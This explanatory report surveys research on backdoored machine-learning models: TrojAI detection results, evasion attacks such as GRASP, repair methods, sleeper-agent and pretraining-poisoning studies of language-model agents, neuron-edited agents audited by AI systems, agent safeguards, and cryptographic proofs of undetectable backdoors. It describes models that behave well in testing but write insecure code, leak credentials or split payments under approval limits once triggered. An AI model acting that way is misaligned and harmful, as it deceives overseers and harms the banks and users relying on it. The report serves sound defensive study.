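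A classifier with 100 classes has 9,900 such pairs, so the search can take a long time. A method from Purdue University cut scanning time by 62 to 99 percent by concentrating on the target classes where the patch was shrinking fastest. Object detectors take even longer to scan because an image contains many boxes that a trigger might affect. Older tools would have needed about 50 hours per model in a round that allowed ten minutes. ODSCAN, another Purdue method, starts with all the boxes and soon drops the unpromising ones, which cut the time to a few hundred seconds.

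Finding triggers in text requires a different search because words, unlike pixel colours, cannot be adjusted by tiny amounts. The teams treated the unknown trigger word as a weighted mixture of the whole vocabulary. The software adjusts the weights gradually, then forces the mixture towards a single word.

An attacker who knows about these methods can make the search fail. Trigger inversion follows a slope towards the trigger, so it needs an almost correct patch to work almost as well as the real trigger. Researchers in the programme designed an attack called GRASP that alters this slope around the trigger. GRASP evaded gradient-based detection without weakening the backdoor.

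### Detection scores

The table gives the highest AUROC that Reese and colleagues list for each family of methods in selected rounds. A dash means they list no result. The right-hand column includes some related methods that don't reconstruct a trigger. For the navigation agents, for example, the software measured how strongly each part of the agent's view influenced its choices, which showed that lethal squares did not steer a backdoored agent away.

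| Task | Round | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion and related methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | June 2020 | – | 0.91 |
| Image classification | February 2021 | – | 0.93 |
| Image classification | September 2022 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Object detection | August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Object detection | February 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Sentiment of a text | March 2021 | – | 0.95 |
| Answering questions about a text | September 2021 | – | 0.92 |
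| Answering questions about a text | August 2023 | 0.97 | – |
| Navigation, fixed type of map | July 2023 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Navigation, random maps | August 2023 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Android malware detection | November 2023 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Malicious network traffic | February 2024 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Language models | April 2024 | – | 1.00 |

These scores are the best of many attempts, so a buyer who picked one detector in advance should expect worse results. Most of the scores are still high, and the programme showed that software can find many backdoors without access to the training data.

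Scores fell furthest when the models became more varied. The August 2022 object detectors came in two designs and used a single dataset, while those from February 2023 used more designs and several datasets. One form of weight analysis dropped from 0.96 to at most 0.56, close to guessing. ODSCAN still scored 0.93, probably because it searches each model for a trigger instead of relying on the model's resemblance to earlier ones.

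The worst results came from a round in August 2024 on models that identify how Windows malware was packed. The five best detectors had an average AUROC of 0.72. The evaluators' breakdown implies that these detectors flagged about 83 percent of the backdoored models but cleared only about 28 percent of the clean ones. A buyer who relied on these detectors would have rejected or investigated most of the clean models.

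An average can also hide a type of trigger that detectors usually miss. In September 2022, accuracy on backdoored image classifiers fell by more than 20 percent when no trigger was a whole-image filter. This is a problem for defence uses because an enemy can attach a patch to a vehicle but can't easily recolour everything the camera sees. In a January 2022 text round, detectors were right about only 32 percent of the models with one kind of phrase trigger and 86 percent of the others.

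### Why detectors did not carry over

Reese and colleagues found that a technique that works for images often fails for language, partly because words don't vary smoothly as pixels do. The networks also differ in structure, so a weight that would be unusual in an image model may be normal in a text model. The general approach could carry over, but the teams had to do a lot of work to adapt it to each new domain.

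Even within a single domain, detectors often performed poorly on models from other rounds. The evaluators tested detectors from each of three image classification rounds on models from the other two. Detectors built for the August 2020 round worked a little on the December 2020 models, but the leading team's did poorly on the February 2021 models. One leading team's later detectors kept some of their performance on the older models, while another's did not. The evaluators could not test older detectors on models from 2022 because a software update prevented the detectors from loading those models.

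One exception was the method that looked for a missing aversion to lethal squares, which scored 0.98 on random maps without any adjustment. It relies on a general property of sabotaged agents, that they overvalue a harmful outcome, and can be used without knowing the trigger.

These results cover a tiny part of what an attacker could do. In the February 2021 round, the settings the evaluators could vary allowed about 900 million different models, and they analysed about 300. Before a buyer could trust a detector, somebody would have to test it on models similar to the one being bought, with triggers that an enemy or a fraudster might choose.

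### Natural trojans and false alarms

Some suspicious behaviour comes from shortcuts that a model learned on its own. If most of the cows in its training pictures stand on grass, a classifier may treat grass as evidence of a cow. Reese and colleagues call such weaknesses natural trojans. Trigger inversion might find that a patch of green texture makes the classifier label a horse as a cow, as a planted trigger would.

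An attacker who discovers the weakness can exploit it whoever caused it, so its origin may not matter to someone deciding whether to use the model, though it matters a great deal when deciding whether to accuse the supplier of sabotage. Reese and colleagues see a benefit in the overlap, since tools built to find backdoors can also find ordinary safety flaws.

Purdue researchers built a filter called Ex-Ray to separate natural triggers from planted ones. It identifies the internal features that normally distinguish two classes, such as cows and horses, then checks which features the suspected trigger changes. If the two sets of features are largely the same, Ex-Ray treats the trigger as natural. Adding Ex-Ray improved the accuracy of one existing scanner by 17 to 41 percent and of another by 25 percent. However, an attacker might choose a trigger that imitates a natural difference, and the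 filter would then dismiss a correct alarm.

The evaluators also trained their models to be as accurate and as resistant to adversarial patches as they reasonably could, so that detectors would have fewer ordinary weaknesses to mistake for backdoors. This made the tests fairer, but a real supplier may not take the same care.

False alarms matter more outside the tests, as with AutoDetect's search for poisoned images, because far fewer than half of all models are likely to have a backdoor. If a buyer screened 10,000 models of which ten had backdoors, a detector that correctly classified 90 percent of the models with backdoors and 90 percent of those without would raise nine correct alarms and 999 false ones.

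### Backdoors that work only some of the time

An attacker could make a backdoor in an object detector less conspicuous by accepting a low attack success rate. The triggers that ODSCAN reconstructed often succeeded only 50 to 70 percent of the time, while adversarial patches succeeded more than half the time on models without backdoors. Because the success rate alone can't distinguish backdoor triggers from adversarial patches, ODSCAN also measures how confident the detector is in each wrong box.

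In the malware rounds, by contrast, weak backdoors were evidently not harder to find. Among the Android malware detectors, the teams' software correctly classified 94 percent of the models whose trigger worked less than about 17 percent of the time, and 86 percent of those whose trigger worked more often. The PDF round showed a similar pattern. These are only correlations, since the models also differed in size and in how the evaluators chose the trigger.

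A backdoor that works only some of the time can still be useful to an attacker. If a trigger gets a fraudulent loan application past a model 20 percent of the time, and each attempt is independent, an attacker who submits ten applications has an 89 percent chance of getting at least one through. The same success rate is much less useful for keeping a single tank hidden.

### Repairing a backdoored model

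Training a large model is expensive, so an owner would rather repair a backdoored model than throw it away. Cryptographers have also proved, under standard assumptions, that some backdoors are impossible to detect in practice, which makes it attractive to clean every model without first checking it for a backdoor. But cleaning usually makes a model perform somewhat worse, with no benefit if the model had no backdoor.

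TrojAI scored repairs by a measure called fidelity:

fidelity = (ASR before − ASR after) / ASR before × accuracy after / accuracy before

ASR is the attack success rate. If a repair cuts it from 90 to 9 percent and lowers accuracy from 95 to 90 percent, fidelity is 0.90 × 0.95, or about 0.85.

A repair method from the research institute SRI worked well on image classifiers. It compares the signals inside the model with those from 300 reference images and corrects them before the model gives its answer. The triggers then worked 7 percent of the time, and accuracy on ordinary images was 96 to 98 percent. Pruning, which removes suspicious weights, did much worse. It scored only 0.52 and reduced the accuracy of clean models to 51 percent. SRI had trained its method on 288 similar classifiers, half of them backdoored. In a separate test, reference images from a different domain raised the attack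 success rate from 18 to 29 percent.

Retraining also worked well on smaller text models. When Purdue researchers retrained such models using reconstructed triggers, the attack success rate fell from 98.7 to 5.8 percent. Another method works without knowledge of the trigger. It retrains the model on clean examples with random labels until the model loses both the backdoor and its ability to perform its task, then restores that ability by training it on a small set of correctly labelled examples.

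Language models were much harder to repair. In the October 2024 round, the highest-scoring entry had a fidelity of 0.52, and the triggers still worked 66 percent of the time. Even 0.52 overstates the entry's success, because the formula gives a clean model full marks for removing the attack. The published averages imply that nine of the 21 test models were clean, so an entry that changed nothing would have scored about 0.43. Another entry reduced attack success to about 40 percent, but the models' scores on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge fell to 25 percent, the same as random guessing.

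The evaluators could measure all this because they had planted the triggers themselves. An owner who doesn't know the trigger can't measure the attack success rate before or after a repair. Even if trigger inversion finds one trigger, there may be others, as the evaluators put up to four in a single model. Reese and colleagues conclude that defenders cannot be certain that a repaired model is clean. They recommend keeping other safeguards, including provenance checks, filters on incoming data and continuous monitoring. They also recommend that a dedicated team or certification body test models before critical use.

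### Have language models made detection obsolete?

Reese and colleagues write in their summary that large language models make traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible". But their results chapters list two perfect scores on language models, from Purdue and SRI in the April 2024 round.

Purdue's method, BAIT, searches for the planted response instead of the trigger. The models in that round had a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the words and word fragments a language model reads and writes, so there were about 33 trillion possible three-token triggers. BAIT gives the model ordinary prompts, tries each token as the start of the answer and checks how the model continues. After most tokens, the continuation depends on the prompt. If one token leads to the same sentence with high probability whatever the prompt, somebody has probably trained the model to produce that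 sentence.

The Purdue researchers also tested BAIT on a larger set of 125 language models, about half of them backdoored. Its average AUROC was 0.98, while older search methods adapted to the task failed, averaging 0.61. BAIT was also efficient enough to use in practice. Microsoft researchers published another scanner for language models in 2026.

The perfect scores are weaker evidence than they look. The April 2024 round had only 12 test models, and a detector that misjudged one model in ten would have a 28 percent chance of getting all 12 right. The backdoors were also unusually easy to find. Each one linked a fixed trigger phrase to a fixed response, and the models had memorised the phrases so thoroughly that they often completed one when given only its first word.

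In later models, the evaluators planted a backdoor that made the model answer the question correctly and then advertise an invented product, with new wording each time. BAIT might miss this because it looks for one recurring sentence. Other researchers have edited a model's weights so that a whole topic, such as computer science, acts as the trigger, which leaves no particular phrase to reconstruct. "Obsolete" is too strong for backdoors with a fixed response, because BAIT found these reliably even in models it had not been tuned for. But the high scores don't show that detection works for backdoors that respond to a topic or vary their wording.

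## Backdoors in language-model agents and what inspection can find

An agent is a language model connected to tools. The model writes text, the software around it carries out any instruction in the expected format, and the result becomes part of what the model reads next. This cycle can run for hours without supervision. A backdoor in an agent can delete files, send a password to a stranger or make a payment, whereas one in a chatbot can only produce bad text.

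Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lazare, veni foras*, a paper from Microsoft, that a backdoor doesn't need to contain the whole attack, because a single short command can start a larger program that the attacker controls. The damage depends on the agent's permissions, meaning the files, accounts and systems it can use. For example, an agent with access to a payment system can lose as much money as its account can spend, while one that can read only a folder of published reports has little to reveal.

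Response time also becomes harder to define. Suppose an agent sends a bank's payment credentials to an attacker at 2:00 and staff shut the agent down at 2:01. The attacker can still use the credentials until somebody cancels them, which could take days if staff believe the incident ended at 2:01. Banks would have to plan for this largely on their own, because supervisors' guidance on model risk doesn't cover agents.

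### Backdoors that survive later training

Researchers often call backdoored language models "sleeper agents", after a 2024 paper of that name by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic. One of their models repeated a hostile sentence whenever the trigger appeared. Another wrote secure code when the prompt stated one year but inserted security flaws when the prompt stated a later year, much as a model might behave well in testing and badly after release.

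Hubinger and colleagues then tried to remove the backdoors with the usual safety training: examples of good behaviour, rewards for it, and adversarial training, which uses prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour. The backdoors survived all three, and adversarial training made them harder to detect, according to the summary in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026).

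Later methods did better. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a simple classifier that used a sleeper agent's internal signals to detect when the agent was about to misbehave, with an AUROC above 0.99. It also cites a specialised form of adversarial training that weakened backdoors without knowledge of the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues object that methods based on internal signals need prompts that activate the backdoor, and a buyer doesn't have these. The classifier is therefore more useful for monitoring a model at runtime than for checking it before purchase.

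*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested what an outsider could do by publishing text on the web, whereas Hubinger and colleagues controlled the training themselves. In this joint study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, the researchers pretrained 72 models with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents each. The trigger was meant to make a model write gibberish. A hundred documents did not work, but 250 did, even though they made up only 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training text.

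An attacker gains little from making a model produce gibberish. Another of the team's backdoors made a model switch from English to German, but further clean training slowly weakened it. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a more useful backdoor would survive the training that turns a model into a working agent. They pretrained models of up to four billion weights on text that was 0.1 percent poisoned, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer.

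Each agent had 32 attempts at each test prompt, and the attack counted as a success if the agent issued the attacker's command at least once. The largest agent did so on 92.7 percent of prompts when the trigger could occur in ordinary work, and on 10.5 percent when the trigger was a rare one that the attacker would have to plant. Allowing 32 attempts makes the attack look more reliable than it is, since an agent that issued the command in only 8 percent of attempts would score about 93 percent. But an agent in daily use may also encounter the trigger many times.

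Ordinary tests did not reveal the backdoor. After pretraining, the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5 percent on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3 percent for an unpoisoned one. A developer who checked the pretrained model for the harmful command would also have found little, because the model had not yet learned the format in which agents work. The clean training that followed made the backdoor usable.

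Hu and colleagues' main experiment used about 100 million tokens of poisoned text, more than 200 times as much as 250 of Souly and colleagues' documents. When Hu and colleagues reduced this to about 500,000 tokens, close to the amount in the 250 documents, the attack still worked some of the time on their largest model, which had four billion weights. Success also rose with model size, but four billion weights is small by current standards, and nobody has shown that the trend continues in today's largest models.

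### When clean data makes poison stronger

Adding clean data to poisoned training data can strengthen a backdoor rather than dilute it, as Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning*. They told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user with a particular name. The lists contained no German. When they fine-tuned the original model on these lists alone, it never answered in German. When they added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users to the training data, the model answered in German 72 percent of the time if a prompt contained the name, and never in the control prompts without it.

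Longer training does not explain this. Training on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps still had no effect, and training on twenty times as many poisoned lists produced German at most 4 percent of the time.

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a simple regression, which in reduced form looks like this:

strength of the trait = a × task + b × trigger

Here the trait is answering in German, the task is writing number lists and the trigger is the name. Task and trigger are each 1 when present and 0 when absent, with weights a and b. Every poisoned example contains both, so those examples only require that a + b = 1, and training tends to link the trait to the task. A model trained only on them therefore tends not to answer in German when a user with that name asks for a story. Adding clean examples, which contain the task without the trigger or the trait, requires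 a = 0 and therefore b = 1, so the name alone now makes the model answer in German.

The effect also appeared with a harmful trait. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned a model on examples of cheating on a grading test, each with an instruction to cheat. When the instruction was present, adding clean examples raised the rate of harmful or otherwise misaligned answers to unrelated questions from 6.7 to 15.7 percent. It did not raise the rate when the instruction was absent. In an image classifier, clean data raised the success rate of a patch trigger from 9.8 to 60.5 percent.

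This is a problem for developers who check each dataset separately. A developer could fine-tune a test model on a suspicious dataset, see no change and approve the dataset, then create the backdoor by mixing it with clean data. To find the backdoor, the developer would have to test a model trained on the final mixture and include the trigger in the test. However, the effect was strongest when the clean data closely resembled the poisoned data, and the language models had at most eight billion weights. One of these models also learned to answer in German from poisoned lists alone when it was trained on 100,000 of them.

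### Searching a finished model for its trigger

Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, built a scanner for language models that needs only the model's files. It works in four steps:

1. Give the model nothing but the marker that normally opens a user's turn, and let it continue the text under 510 different settings. Language models memorise some of their training data, and backdoored models tend to reproduce the poisoned examples more readily than the clean ones.
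2. Search the outputs for recurring strings, using a technique that biologists use to find patterns in DNA.
3. Put pieces of these strings in front of ordinary questions and score how much each piece affects the model like a trigger.
4. Test whether any of the ten best candidates greatly changes the model's behaviour.

The third step combines three signals. One comes from attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token influences the processing of a later one. In a backdoored model, the tokens of the trigger attend mainly to one another, and the rest of the prompt gives them little weight. Another signal is a fall in entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about its next token:

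H = −Σ p ln(p)

The sum runs over all possible tokens, and p is the probability of each. H is about 4.6 when 100 tokens are equally likely, and falls to zero if the trigger makes one token certain. The third signal is how unlikely the model's normal answer becomes once the candidate is in the prompt.

These signals can't show malice, because a harmless model also changes its output sharply when a user asks it to answer in Spanish. The scanner therefore has to find a strong effect that nobody intended. Its search is easier because an inexact version of a trigger often activates the backdoor too. In the smallest model tested, a single token from the trigger did so about half the time, so a scanner that finds only part of a trigger may still expose the backdoor.

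Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models and 13 clean ones, with between 270 million and 14 billion weights. The trigger led to one fixed response in 41 of the backdoored models and to insecure code in the other six. The scanner caught 36 of the 41 and found a working trigger in five of the six. It raised no false alarms on the clean models, but 13 models are too few for this to be more than weak evidence. A scanner that wrongly flagged a fifth of all clean models would still have about a 5 percent chance of getting all 13 right.

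In Microsoft's tests, BAIT, which did very well in Purdue's own tests, found 77 percent of the backdoored versions of an eight-billion-weight model, while Microsoft's scanner found 83 percent. BAIT did not finish within 24 hours on the smallest model, which has a large vocabulary. Each scanner has thus done best in tests run by its developers.

Microsoft acknowledges that its scanner needs the model's files, so it cannot check a model available only through an online service. The scanner also works best when the trigger leads to a fixed response. To catch insecure code, Bullwinkel and colleagues had to add a program that looks for security flaws. Scanning a payment agent would require an equivalent test for suspicious payments, and therefore some idea of what the attacker wanted.

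A trigger without a fixed wording is even harder to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor that responds to people who sound obsessed with a fictional franchise. The researchers generated 512 texts from the model, and only one was related to the backdoor. They used a single sampling setting, so the full scanner might recover more. Even a perfect scan of the weights would not cover an agent's other parts, such as its stored memory and the software that carries out its instructions.

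### Inspecting the weights directly

The scanner works by recovering poisoned examples that the model has memorised, and there may be none if someone altered the finished model without training it. In November 2026, Zeng and colleagues turned capable agents into sleeper agents by changing fewer than ten neurons, the small units that make up a network, while leaving benchmark scores nearly unchanged. The altered versions of one model completed 37 of 88 computer tasks, and the original completed 41. A buyer with only the altered version would have no reason to find its score suspicious.

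Pogorelec and The Hacker News' *Microsoft Researchers Show AI Agents Can Be Backdoored* (2026) both report that Microsoft had seen no real attackers use the technique. That is only mildly reassuring, because the research had just come out. An attacker would need write access to the model's weights. According to The Hacker News, that could come from a stolen account or access to the system that builds the model.

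Zeng and colleagues also tested whether AI systems could find the alterations. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 one model at a time, with up to two hours to examine each. The two systems could inspect the weights and run the model, but they had no original to compare it with and no hint about the trigger.

| Auditor | Models inspected | Judged altered | Judged clean | No decision |
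|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 114 altered | 83 | 0 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 103 clean | 1 | 0 | 102 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 114 altered | 64 | 47 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 103 clean | 2 | 96 | 5 |

GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, the two auditors, were usually right when they classified a model as altered. But their results were little help to a buyer who wanted to know that a model was safe, because GPT-6 Astra never classified any model as clean and Claude Opus 5.5 classified 47 altered models as clean.

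The researchers then turned some of the auditors' methods into a fixed detector. It uses weight analysis, as TrojAI's teams did, and combines five measurements of a model's weights into one probability. They fitted it to 151 of the models and tested it on the other 66. Without a reference model, it flagged 32 of 35 altered models (91.4 percent) and 3 of 31 clean ones (9.7 percent).

These figures probably overstate the detector's accuracy. All the altered models were variants of the same three originals, so the detector had already been given models similar to those in its test. The researchers also based three of the five measurements on their knowledge of how they had made the alterations. With only the two measurements inspired by the AI auditors, the detector caught the same share of altered models but wrongly flagged 32 percent of clean ones. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they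 tested only one family of alterations.

Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes the threat as detectable by the most advanced AI agents. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers, is more careful in a statement that Pogorelec quotes, saying that these agents can spot suspicious changes but that reliable detection requires comparing the model's weights with the originals. Ordinary fine-tuning changes weights throughout a model, whereas this kind of tampering makes large changes in a few places, which a comparison can reveal.

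Comparing a model with the original it was made from is the more reliable method, but the original must be trustworthy. Many models on public sites are compressed, fine-tuned or merged versions of others, and a supplier may not say which models it used. Like a checksum, a comparison also misses a backdoor already in the original, such as one from poisoned pretraining.

### What a flag is worth

As with TrojAI's detectors, the value of a flag depends on how common altered models are. Let r be the share of models that are altered, d the share of altered models that the detector flags, and f the share of clean models that it wrongly flags. Then

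probability that a flagged model is altered = d × r / (d × r + f × (1 − r))

If one model in 1,000 is altered, and the detector has a detection rate of d = 0.914 and a false-positive rate of f = 0.097, the probability that a flagged model is altered is about 0.9 percent. Out of 100,000 models, 100 are altered and the detector catches about 91 of them, but it also flags about 9,700 clean ones.

Nobody knows the real share of altered models, and it surely varies by source. If a buyer has reason to think one in ten of a supplier's models is altered, the same flag means a 51 percent chance that the model is altered. Knowing where a model came from therefore helps a buyer interpret a scan as well as avoid bad suppliers.

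A clean result also makes it less likely that a model has been altered, but only by this type of tampering. In the example with one altered model in 1,000, the chance falls to about one in 10,500 for a model that passes.

A second check would remove many false alarms. If GPT-6 Astra audited every flagged model, performed as it did in the table and made its mistakes independently of the detector, about 67 altered and 94 clean models would remain flagged, so around 41 percent of the remaining flags would be correct. But 33 of the 100 altered models would now go undetected, and at two hours each the audits could take more than 19,000 hours of machine time. The errors are also unlikely to be fully independent, since the detector uses some of the same clues as the auditors.

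Wrongly rejecting a free public model does little harm if there are many alternatives, but rejecting a bank's main fraud model because of one flag would be expensive. A manager who has seen a hundred false alarms may also ignore the next alarm. If staff had a trusted original of the model, they could settle most of these cases by checking what had changed.

### What safeguards cost in speed

Because no scan can prove a model safe, Microsoft recommends combining scans with limits on what an agent can do. These safeguards slow work down at different points.

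Provenance checks take time before an agent starts work, but hardly any afterwards. Unlike a checksum, a digital signature lets a buyer confirm who signed the model, but Zeng and colleagues note that it doesn't show that the model is safe. Pogorelec reports that Microsoft also advises comparing a model with its declared original before deployment and after every update. An urgent update then has to wait for the check. A company that updates its model monthly and has to rely on the detector without an original can expect about one false alarm a year. Each time, staff would hold back the update until they had investigated.

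Minimal permissions delay an agent only when it needs a file or account that it can't reach and someone has to grant access. Running the agent's code in an isolated environment and restricting its network connections can keep a hidden command from reaching other systems or sending data to an attacker, but these measures also block legitimate work that nobody anticipated. None of these controls stops a backdoor from misusing a permission that the job requires, such as a payment agent's ability to make payments.

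Human approval of high-impact actions takes the most time. If an agent makes 400 payments a day and a person needs two minutes to check each one, checking them all takes more than 13 hours. If only the 20 payments above $10,000 need approval, the checks take 40 minutes, but a backdoored agent could still send almost $3.8 million a day by keeping the other 380 just below the threshold. An automatic limit on the total value of unapproved payments would block most of that money without slowing a normal day's work.

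Requiring human approval also takes away much of the benefit of an agent that works unattended. If an agent requests permission at 11 p.m. and nobody answers until 8 a.m., its work is delayed by nine hours. A company that can't accept this delay can employ reviewers at night or let the agent proceed without approval, but letting it proceed removes the protection. Reviewers may also approve a harmful payment because the recipient seems plausible, or a harmful command because it looks like routine maintenance.

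Zeng and colleagues recommend logging an agent's commands, file changes and network calls so that staff can spot misbehaviour. Logging adds almost no delay, and it can help staff notice misbehaviour sooner if a person or an automatic alert system checks the log while the agent is working. Staff cannot use the log to recover credentials that the agent has already sent, but it may help them identify which ones to cancel.

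## A loan model from an outside supplier: backdoors that testing cannot find

Scanners for language models miss some backdoors because of practical limits that better engineering might overcome. But cryptographers have proved that no practical scanner can find the backdoors in certain models. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan classifier. The model reads an applicant's name, age, income, address and requested amount, then approves or rejects the loan.

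The supplier in the example keeps a secret key. For any application the model would reject, the supplier can use the key to find a small change that will get it approved. Changing the last few digits of the requested amount might be enough. The supplier can then sell approvals to people with bad credit. As with other backdoors, checking the model's accuracy on past loans won't reveal this one.

### What "undetectable" means

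A backdoor is computationally undetectable if every efficient test gives almost the same results on backdoored models as on honestly trained ones. In symbols, for every efficient test,

|P(test flags a backdoored model) − P(test flags an honest model)| ≤ a negligible amount

A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, where n represents the size of the problem. An amount is negligible if it shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² or 1 over any other fixed power of n as n grows. So if an efficient scanner flags 60 percent of backdoored models, it also flags almost exactly 60 percent of models without a backdoor, and the bank cannot use its flags to distinguish between them.

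Someone with unlimited computing power could still find the backdoor by trying every possible key. Encryption has the same theoretical weakness, but this rarely matters because the search would take far too long.

### A tester who can only query the model

One of the two main theorems covers a tester who submits applications and sees only the decisions. It holds for every training procedure and assumes only that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most of modern cryptography depends on them.

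The theorem relies on digital signatures. Someone with a secret key can sign a message, and anyone can check the signature with a public key, but nobody can forge a signature without the secret key. The backdoored model answers normally unless the details of a loan application contain a valid signature, in which case the supplier controls the answer.

The backdoored model and the original disagree only on applications that contain a valid signature, so a tester who found one without the key would have forged a signature. Any efficient way of finding these applications would therefore be an efficient way of forging signatures, which the assumption rules out. This holds even if the tester has seen other altered applications, so a customer who has bought one approval can't use it to work out another.

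In this theorem, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues do not try to hide the signature check from someone who reads the model's weights, though they show that it can fit into a large network with little extra machinery. They also show how to rewrite any neural network so that it behaves as before but further training never changes it, which would protect the backdoor from fine-tuning. A bank that tried to fine-tune such a model would probably notice that nothing had changed.

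### A tester who sees the weights

The other theorem gives the tester the weights, the network's design and the training data, but covers a much narrower class of models. These models use random Fourier features, and they decide by computing

sign of Σ wᵢ × cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ))

Here x is the application written as a list of numbers, and gᵢ · x is a weighted sum of those numbers. The supplier draws every gᵢ and bᵢ at random and leaves them fixed. Training sets only the weights wᵢ, which determine how much each cosine counts.

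A dishonest supplier can run the correct algorithm on the correct data and tamper only with the random numbers, giving them a hidden pattern. The supplier can then use the pattern to alter a loan application so that the cosines change sign, which reverses the decision.

Telling such numbers from truly random ones is a known problem called continuous learning with errors. It is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe that even quantum computers can't solve these lattice problems efficiently, and they base quantum-resistant encryption on them. Since the rest of the training is the same in both cases, anyone with a test that recognised backdoored models could finish the training with a suspicious set of numbers, test the resulting model, and so solve a problem believed to be too hard to solve efficiently.

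This backdoor is easy to copy, unlike the signature backdoor. The supplier makes the same change to every application, so a customer who compares one application before and after can make that change to others and undercut the supplier.

### What the proofs do not cover

Most neural networks also start from random weights, but training then changes all of them. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues call their result for visible weights a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor would survive that training. Many credit and fraud models are large collections of decision trees rather than neural networks, so this theorem doesn't apply to them. Both theorems describe what happens as n grows, so a bank can't use them to determine whether a particular model is large enough for the guarantee to be meaningful.

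*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) describes another weakness in the lattice-based backdoor. Someone without the key can efficiently find alterations that work even better than the supplier's. The backdoor therefore gives the supplier no exclusive power, although the tampering remains undetectable.

Their own backdoor does give exclusive power, and it works in deep networks as long as the first layer stays random and compresses the input. Even a tester with unlimited computing power would do only slightly better than guessing. However, this backdoor makes the model produce almost the same output for two very different inputs, rather than reversing a decision after a small change. The guarantee also gets stronger with more compression, so it suits images with thousands of pixels better than a loan form with a few dozen fields.

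*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) extended the theory to models that a supplier has scrambled to protect its trade secrets. Bogdanov and colleagues consider the scrambling technique far from practical. They describe *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) and *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) as more practical work on image classifiers, with weaker forms of undetectability. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) describes working software for the original lattice-based backdoor. None of this proves that a supplier could hide a backdoor from a bank that can read every detail of an ordinary tree-based loan model.

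For models that do use random features, the bank could supply the random numbers itself and require a cryptographic proof that the supplier used them. Producing the proof takes the supplier considerably more work than training the model does. This approach also helps only a bank that can specify the whole training procedure in advance, and many banks hire a supplier because they lack that expertise.

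### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a defence that cleans a model without first checking it for a backdoor. The paper compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none. To decide a loan application, the bank runs the model on other, random-looking applications, never on the application itself, and combines the outputs.

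Their simplest example is a program that adds numbers but gives wrong answers on 15 percent of inputs. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u, uses the program to compute x + u and y − u, and then uses it to add the two results. The u cancels out, leaving x + y. Someone who had planted an error at one x and y could not predict which inputs the program would receive. Each of the three answers is wrong 15 percent of the time, so all three are correct at least 55 percent of the time, and a majority vote over enough repetitions is almost always correct.

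This works for a loan model only if the true relationship between applications and repayment has a suitable form, such as one close to a weighted sum, a polynomial or a shallow decision tree. The supplier can't affect this, because it depends on the borrowers rather than the model. The cleaned model is accurate on average and gives essentially the same answers whether or not the original had a backdoor.

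Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues call their evidence preliminary. Real repayment behaviour may be too irregular for the method to work. If the behaviour is simple enough, a bank with good records could perhaps train its own model without the supplier.

An earlier proposal, in the 2022 paper, was to add random noise to each application several times and average the model's answers. This cancels the effect of small alterations, but a supplier who knows how much noise the bank adds can make larger ones.

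### When a bank could catch a triggered application

A bank could also leave the model unchanged and try to detect applications that contain the trigger as they arrive. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this as a game. The attacker chooses a model with no backdoor, and the trigger is then drawn at random from the possible inputs. The attacker must change the model's answer on the trigger and may change it on other inputs, provided the answer changes on at most a share ε of all inputs. The defender receives either the original model with an ordinary input or the altered model with its trigger, and has to say which.

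The defender can collect the model's answers on random inputs and use them to predict its answer on the suspicious one. A mismatch suggests a trigger. Repeating this with new samples and taking a majority vote makes the prediction more reliable. With unlimited computing power, the best defender's chance of failure is roughly proportional to

VC dimension × ε

until it reaches one half, which is no better than guessing. The VC dimension measures how flexible a class of models is. It is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a model for every possible combination of yes and no answers. If it is 1,000 and the backdoor affects one input in a million, the product is 0.001 and the defence nearly always works. With a VC dimension of ten million, the guarantee is gone.

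Real defenders have limited computing power, so they need an efficient defence. Christiano and colleagues prove that one exists for every class of models that an algorithm can learn efficiently. Under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence exists for the class of all reasonably sized circuits, which can represent almost any program. Decision trees of moderate size are easy to defend if all inputs are equally likely, but some loan applications are more likely than others.

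The theorems depend on the trigger being chosen at random. This fits a supplier who sells approvals to anyone who pays and can't choose the customers, but not one who wants a loan for one known person, because that supplier can design the backdoor around that person's application.

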